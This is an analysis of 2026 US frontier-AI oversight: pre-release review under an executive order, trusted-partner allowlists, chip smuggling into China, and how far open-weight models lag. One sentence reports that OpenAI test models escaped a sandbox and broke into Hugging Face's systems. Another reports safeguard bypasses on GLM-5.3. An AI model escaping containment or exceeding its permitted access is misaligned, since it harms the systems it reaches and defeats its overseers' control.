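Commerce could solve part of the problem without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Every developer would then know the threshold, and Anthropic's competitors would face the same rule. BIS would still have to decide whether the control covered access to a model or only its transfer.

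Some proposals in Congress would give Commerce more information without adding restrictions. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill targets Chinese customers who rent chips and would not determine who may use a model.

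Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to go further and write meaningful standards and a defined process. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, likewise criticizes the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and of proportionate remedies for problems. Under a better system, the government might have ordered Anthropic to fix one safeguard by a deadline, or to suspend one feature, before imposing a worldwide license requirement.

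Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a law imposing "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also said the government should be able to block models that the testing found to pose "unacceptable risks", with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

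In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under that rule, Lutnick would have needed a judge's agreement in June, and the bypass that Amazon found would almost certainly not have been enough to get it.

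Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They have a point about the threshold, because a risk can be unacceptable long before it is both imminent and catastrophic, and waiting until it is both may leave it too late to withdraw a model. The draft also would not require evaluators to have a license, making it harder to ensure that they are as qualified as Amodei had wanted. However, a court hearing would protect developers from the kind of order Anthropic received, and judges can act within days in an emergency.

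The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

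## Trusted partners: who gets new models before the public

On 26 June 2026, the day Howard Lutnick let the organizations in Annex A use Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The White House had asked OpenAI to start with a small group but issued no order and cited no export law, so this allowlist depended on OpenAI's agreement. By August, officials had written a framework for reviewing other advanced models before release, but did not publish it.

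### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump's order of 2 June gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a review system with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on the model's scores on classified tests of hacking ability. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to help them protect critical infrastructure.

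The 30-day period was a compromise. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Just Security points out that the order never defines "trusted partner". The order also doesn't specify how long the partners' head start lasts, or whether the government keeps its own access after 30 days. A developer that gave officials a model on 1 September could release it to partners on 1 October, but the order sets no date for a public launch and doesn't let officials set one. WilmerHale reads it as requiring no government approval for public release.

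The order's clause ruling out mandatory licensing or preclearance limits only what officials can do under the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have by law, and Lutnick used one of those powers ten days later. A developer also could not sue if officials violated the clause on licensing, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

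### Who runs the review

The Commerce Department's formal role is small. The text the White House issued puts three other bodies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the Defense Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They only have to consult Commerce. BGR Group notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation.

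| Office | Role in the order | Known role in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design the tests and the framework | NSA has held talks with leading developers |
| Director of NSA | Decides which models are covered | No decisions made public |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Consulted on the design and on which models are covered | Their offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
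| Commerce, through its standards institute (NIST) | Consulted on the design | Its AI testing center tested GPT-5.6 |
| Developers | Choose whether to take part, and help select partners | OpenAI submitted at least two models |

Commerce has done more in practice because its testing center, CAISI, had already done this kind of work. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Commerce signed similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

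The center has since lost some of its independence. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

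NSA has a conflict of interest. It has the expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it also wants to use such models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The article also cites a New York Times report that NSA was experimenting with a version of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

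An agency that breaks into foreign networks benefits from having a powerful model before others can use it to find and fix the flaws the agency could exploit. The NSA's director therefore has a reason to set a low threshold, which would give the agency early access to more models. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a developer's model during the review, but the terms are in the unpublished framework.

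### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies

In the spring, the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give 70 more organizations access to an early version of Mythos, which 50 already had. The White House was worried about national security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those users and the government, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House's cyber and science offices asked it to limit the release. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence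 agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean it merely gave officials the names. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. TechSpot relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his staff, so officials probably approved the list.

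OpenAI cooperated but said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from many people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. OpenAI also believed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. If that is right, the delay may have hindered defenders more than attackers.

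The restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official rejected the term "green light," saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

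The government or companies it had approved had access to GPT-5.6 for about six weeks, including the month of previews, before the public could use it. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the last two weeks of testing were worthwhile, because officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports.

### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had described the GPT-5.6 preview as a stopgap until officials finished the framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met its deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. The next day, White House staff went through the document with selected companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those that sent representatives, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity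 Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only the selected companies would know the details.

Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to their account, reported in Axios' *Scoop* on the framework, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

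The executive order, by contrast, based coverage on hacking ability alone and did not distinguish between closed and open models. "National security risks" could also include, for example, help with biological weapons. Officials may still use the classified hacking tests to decide which closed models count, but a developer that has not seen the framework cannot know whether they do.

Under the reported security terms, the model must stay in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. These terms protect developers as well as the public. The Congressional Research Service had warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for hackers.

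Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage shows officials roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem and does not address risks that arise earlier. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review in the last 30 days before a launch could easily come too late to prevent an incident like that. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* complains more broadly that the leaked terms do not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety.

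### The exemption for open models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the day after the meeting. According to Axios' sources, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

That statement is easy to defend because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. For the same reason, skipping the review before release is harder to justify, since it is officials' only chance to get a problem fixed. Hospitals and banks could also benefit from a few weeks' head start before everyone else gets the weights.

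The administration has not explained the exemption for open models, but there is a reasonable argument for it. Chinese developers publish many open models and would not submit them to the NSA, so the review would slow only their American competitors. Nvidia also had contact with officials, though this does not show that it won the exemption. Its staff attended the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

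A developer could in theory avoid review by publishing its model's weights. The leading companies are unlikely to do this just to save 30 days, because they make money by selling access to models that nobody else can copy.

### How to become a trusted partner

By September, many companies wanted to be on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership in the "trusted partner" program as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but reported that people outside the administration did not know how it worked. In August, Axios could not find out who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could.

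There may be no single list, which is part of the confusion. Under the order, each developer works with the government to choose partners, so every covered model could have its own list. GPT-5.6 went to about 20 companies, while Annex A named more than 100 organizations for Mythos 5. Developers also run their own programs, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A company in one of these programs might reasonably consider itself a trusted partner without knowing whether officials had approved it.

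A regional hospital group that wants early access would not know whether to ask OpenAI, the National Cyber Director or its own software supplier. BIS publishes its list of approved chip designers and a procedure for applying to join it. Early access to models has no such procedure, so places are likely to go to companies that developers and officials already know, even though the order singled out rural hospitals and community banks for help.

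Developers outside the August meetings have a similar problem. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organizations from the left and right in writing to the White House to ask it to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. Stan also notes that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

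The disadvantage is probably small for now, because Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. It will matter more to a company that is catching up. If its next model might be covered, it needs to know months ahead that it may have to set up secure storage and access logs and allow 30 days before launch.

The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October. That day, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

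### Which later models went through it?

The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model, which he called a "productive process". He stressed that the review was voluntary but said that OpenAI "of course did it".

OpenAI also had its own safety concerns about Astra. It slowed the model's development in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

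OpenAI first released Astra to organizations in its Daybreak Access program and promised wider access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The government reviewed Astra, but it is unclear whether officials helped choose either group. If they did not, OpenAI drew up the allowlist itself.

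OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers and outside developers on the same day, 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), so it did not repeat the public waiting period it had with GPT-5.6. Selected partners could still have received the model quietly before then, and officials could have tested it. A review seems likely because the model's predecessor had one, but it is unconfirmed.

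The same is true of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November. In June, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to some future models, and that could well include Mythos 5.2. But it is unconfirmed whether the model went through the framework or whether officials helped choose who got it.

| Model | Public release | Government review beforehand? | Who got it first |
|---|---|---|---|
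| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | Yes | About 20 companies, reportedly with government approval |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Yes | Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access program |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Unconfirmed | Subscribers and developers, all on the same day |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Announced in November | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

GPT-5.6 came out before the framework existed, so Astra is the only one of these models that officials are known to have reviewed and could have reviewed under the framework.

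### Is this licensing under another name?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president now in effect decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A supporter of lighter regulation makes a similar criticism in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The law firm Ropes & Gray is milder in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describing the order as voluntary in form but noting how many review procedures it creates.

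The administration responds that the order does not authorize licensing and that companies make their own release decisions. This is formally correct, because a licensing system makes it illegal to release a model without permission, and no law stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But it had just seen Anthropic withdraw two models because of Lutnick's letter, a use of export controls that the Center for American Progress calls an implicit threat to every later model. OpenAI also said it had accepted the limits because they were "the strongest path to broader availability". This suggests it feared that refusing would mean fewer customers or a longer wait.

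Doubts about whether export law covers access to a model do little to weaken the threat, because a developer that thinks such a letter is unlawful still has to obey it or risk criminal penalties while a court decides. The developer is better off limiting a model to 20 customers for two weeks than litigating for months.

The critics are largely right about GPT-5.6. Officials told OpenAI which customers it could serve and when it could serve everyone else, and the company had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The evidence about later models is weaker. Altman confirmed a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the known delay came from OpenAI's own policy, and the model went on sale to everyone at once. The Center for American Progress describes an administration "individually approving" new models, but the public evidence for that comes mainly from one release in June and July.

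A formal license might suit developers better. An applicant for an export license knows which agency decides and what review policy it follows, and gets a decision. OpenAI received only a request, and neither it nor its customers could look up the criteria. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. Khan blamed officials who had dismissed the risks of AI and so had not hired the experts they needed.

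The Center for American Progress also worries that the administration could abuse its control over access. It could give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a model before an election, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The Center presents no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect such favoritism if the administration kept the names of its chosen partners and the reasons for its decisions secret.

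The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. The administration could fairly reply that only a voluntary arrangement, not a law, was available in the summer of 2026. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework after his 2023 testimony there, and that it still had not.

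### How much has to stay secret?

The order requires the tests of hacking ability to be classified, for good reason. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to look safer than it is. An attacker could also use detailed results to learn which models are best at breaking into which systems.

The case for hiding the names of trusted partners is weaker. A public list of organizations with early access would show hackers which accounts, if stolen, could get them into an unreleased model. But a large partner's early access is hard to hide for long, since many of its employees will know about it.

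Neither argument applies to the rest of the framework. The government could publish a general definition of a covered model, the requirements for partners, the office that takes applications and the time limit for a decision without revealing any test questions. The order neither requires nor forbids this. A dishonest applicant could use published requirements to prepare a more convincing application. BIS accepts that risk with data centers and chip designers, and relies on its reviewers to catch such applicants.

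AI companies and the government could name the partners once a model is on general sale. Hackers would then gain little from knowing who had it first, and journalists and members of Congress could check whether officials had favored anyone. OpenAI and the government could have named the GPT-5.6 partners on 9 July, when the model went on sale to everyone.

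## How well the lists keep technology from adversaries

Smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China despite US export controls, and Chinese developers publish models that match what American companies sold a few months earlier. Neither fact settles whether Commerce's allowlists work, because controls that leak can still slow an adversary down, and even controls that do so may work no better than a blocklist would have.

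The two broadest allowlists have hardly been tested in practice. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and Annex A had legal force for four days. The evidence on chips therefore comes mostly from the license requirements for China and the Entity List, and the evidence on models comes mostly from a list that Anthropic drew up itself.

### Counting smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. It estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

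Epoch AI reached this number by combining two methods. It first collected cases from indictments and press investigations, which totaled about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then discounted the weaker allegations and scaled up the rest to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a middle estimate of 530,000.

The scaling depends on a guess about how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI chose 25 percent as its middle value, partly because of research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Suppose that 150,000 of the reported H100 equivalents really arrived (an invented figure):

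| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 187,500 |
| 25 percent | 600,000 |
| 10 percent | 1,500,000 |

This one guess produces nearly the whole of Epoch AI's range for the method, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The reported cases involving Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro make up about 89 percent of the total, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be in a warehouse in Malaysia, the total would fall by more than a third.

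The second estimate starts with sellers inside China, where dealing in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). It did the same for 2025 with wider ranges, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The total was about 700,000 chips.

Much of this method comes from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings, which implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

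The table gives the main estimates as Epoch AI converted them. The third estimate comes from an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
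| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS approach for half of its model, so a mistake about the number of Chinese vendors would affect all of them.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smugglers have much more reason to lie to customs officers in Malaysia than in China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, such as a stop in a third port, but a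 sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

Counts limited to documented chips are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with government or defense ties, bought 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS thinks the actual flow is almost certainly larger. India is not among the five countries that BIS added to its license requirement in November.

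### Prosecutions and inspections

In the largest case, federal prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. They allege that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. Apart from Megaspeed, the other cases on Epoch AI's list are much smaller. A plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s, and the ALX Solutions case involves about 1,600.

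Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four federal cases since 2025 that follow the same route, with shell companies and false paperwork. Dennis also notes that BIS's budget for policing this trade is a fraction of the money that moves through it.

BIS can stop shipments much faster than prosecutors can bring charges. In the Supermicro case, it put a hold on deliveries to the front company long before the indictment became public. But someone has to become suspicious first, and BIS relies heavily on sellers for that, which works only if they want to find problems. Epoch AI's figure for Megaspeed, for example, comes from comparing the 136,000 chips the company imported with the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia's own staff found in its data centers.

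Foreign customs officers also intercept some shipments. Malaysia began requiring permits to ship American AI chips in 2025, under US pressure, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That gave its customs officers a Malaysian law to enforce. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars, reports that in June 2026 they seized 72 servers whose owners had declared them as "computer components". The shipment in October carried a similar false label. The two shipments were worth about $25 million in US dollars together, less than 1 percent of the gap in the trade statistics for the previous two years.

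The trade in restricted chips is not very well hidden. In November, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one said it got the chips from Malaysia. The companies' advertisements don't prove that they have any chips, but they suggest that the companies are not very afraid of getting caught.

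### Rented chips

All of these estimates leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting was generally legal until the November rule, so there were no indictments to count, and the contracts are private. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

In November 2026, researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces may show which chip a developer used, but presumably not whether it was smuggled into Shanghai or rented in Malaysia. BIS may get its first real figures from the data centers that must apply for licenses by February 2027, at least from those that report honestly.

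### Do leaky controls still slow China down?

Defenders of the controls argue that even if some chips get through, smuggled chips cost more, arrive in smaller lots and come without the manufacturer's support, so a Chinese developer gets less computing power for its money.

Epoch AI's cases partly support this. One broker charged $103 million for chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's prices, and another charged $230 million for chips worth $180 million. At those markups, $1 billion would buy chips worth about $490 million to $780 million.

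Buying chips in small lots hampers training models more than running them. One Chinese vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 40 percent of their top speed, 300 H100s would need about 27 years to perform 10^26 operations, while the 660,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled would need less than five days if they were all in one place. The smuggled chips are enough for frontier training only if someone can bring a large share of them together. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations are therefore more worrying than the marketplace listings, because each involves tens of thousands of chips.

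Since 2022, 72 percent of global AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Export controls are surely part of the reason, but American companies have also spent heavily on data centers, and Beijing has held back imports that Washington allowed. The figures do not separate the effect of the controls from these other causes. They also do not cover chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

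The United States leads China seven to one in chips, but the best public models from American companies are so far only months ahead of Chinese ones. Computing power is therefore not the only factor. More chips may matter more for serving customers and running experiments, which a comparison of finished models doesn't capture. Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap by copying.

### Chinese substitutes

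The critics' main argument is that export controls create customers for Huawei. They expect Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia to buy worse domestic chips, and those orders to fund the development of better ones. The United States would eventually lose both the market and its leverage.

Huawei has grown. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that the company aimed to produce 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, cites a CNAS average of several forecasts for 2026 of 390,000 H200 equivalents.

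But the same sources show that the substitutes are still well behind Nvidia's chips. The Ascend 910C has about 60 percent of the H100's performance, and Huawei plans to release a chip close to the H200 only at the end of 2027, about four years after Nvidia announced the H200. Chinese chips often have defects, and many developers share the supply, which makes large training runs difficult. Huawei's best chip also relied on foreign manufacturing, since it apparently used dies that TSMC made for a front company.

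H100s and H200s have the same TPP, so the forecast for Huawei can be compared with the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI estimates that about 480,000 H100 equivalents reached China illegally in 2025, more than Huawei was expected to make in 2026. If both figures are roughly right, smugglers have been a larger source of computing power than the domestic industry that the controls supposedly created.

When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and it later did much the same with the H200. China's government evidently wants a domestic chip industry whether or not the United States sells it chips. Critics of the controls can reply that the controls taught China not to depend on American suppliers. That is plausible, but if so, relaxing the controls now would do little to undo the damage.

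### How long a model allowlist can protect a lead

Allowlists for AI models are limited mainly by how soon someone publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. A US allowlist cannot control who uses open weights released by a Chinese developer.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the overall gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026. He started with the score of the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index that combines many tests. The first public closed model to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1, came out 93 days before the measurement. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

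Hacking ability matters more for the lists in this case. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Measure | Date | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
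| Hacking, Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Overall, Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |
| Overall, Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | About 6 |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, put open models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on hacking through most of 2025. An open model can be closer to the frontier on hacking than it is overall. US government testers at NIST found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of a model from February 2026, while its overall abilities matched those of one from December 2025.

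The history of Anthropic's Mythos models fits these numbers. The company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations. By September, Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that comparable models "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. In December, about five months after Lutnick had limited Mythos 5 to the organizations in Annex A, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

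An allowlist for a particular level of hacking ability is therefore useful for perhaps half a year, and officials who spend two months deciding who belongs on it use up a third of that time. On the day Lutnick issued Annex A, Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. "Moot" overstates the case, because six months is long enough to fix a good deal of software, and the closed models keep improving in the meantime.

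### Getting around a list of users

Instead of waiting for an open model, an adversary can use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. It can spread its questions over many accounts or buy access through a reseller. A short list of approved organizations makes this harder, because distillation takes many questions and an unusual volume is easier to spot among a hundred customers than among millions.

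Stolen credentials are a problem even at low volume. The developer's servers check that a request comes from an approved account, and someone who has taken over an employee's account looks like the employee. The risk grows with the list. Suppose that each organization has 50 users and that each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a given month (both numbers are invented, and the accounts are assumed to be independent):

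10 organizations, 500 accounts: 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 percent chance of at least one compromised account

100 organizations, 5,000 accounts: 1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99 percent

Stronger login checks can lower the odds that any given account is stolen, and the developer can close an account when it notices odd activity. A stolen account that works for a day is of little use for copying a model, but that may be long enough to find one serious flaw in a bank's software.

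### What defenders did with their head start

Most of what is known about the benefits comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's allowlist. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

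Finding a flaw helps only once someone fixes it, and fixes have lagged far behind discoveries. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by early November, 217 of them marked as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck sells security products, but its numbers come from Anthropic's record.

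But those numbers miss an important part of the work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the public record covers only open-source projects. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the fix doesn't appear there. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities in October, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). Microsoft belongs to Glasswing, so its early access may have led to some of these fixes, but nobody outside the company can tell how many.

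The security expert Bruce Schneier is more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing details, and he disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. One of Anthropic's own figures supports his case. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that these companies were repairing their own code, which is much quicker than asking volunteers to repair it. If so, code ownership affects the speed of repairs more than access to the restricted model does.

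Under the usual convention, a researcher who reports a flaw in someone else's software waits 90 days before publishing it. If a partner reports a flaw on day 100 of a 180-day head start, the deadline falls on day 190, when attackers may already have a comparable model. Fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying published fixes that had not yet reached users.

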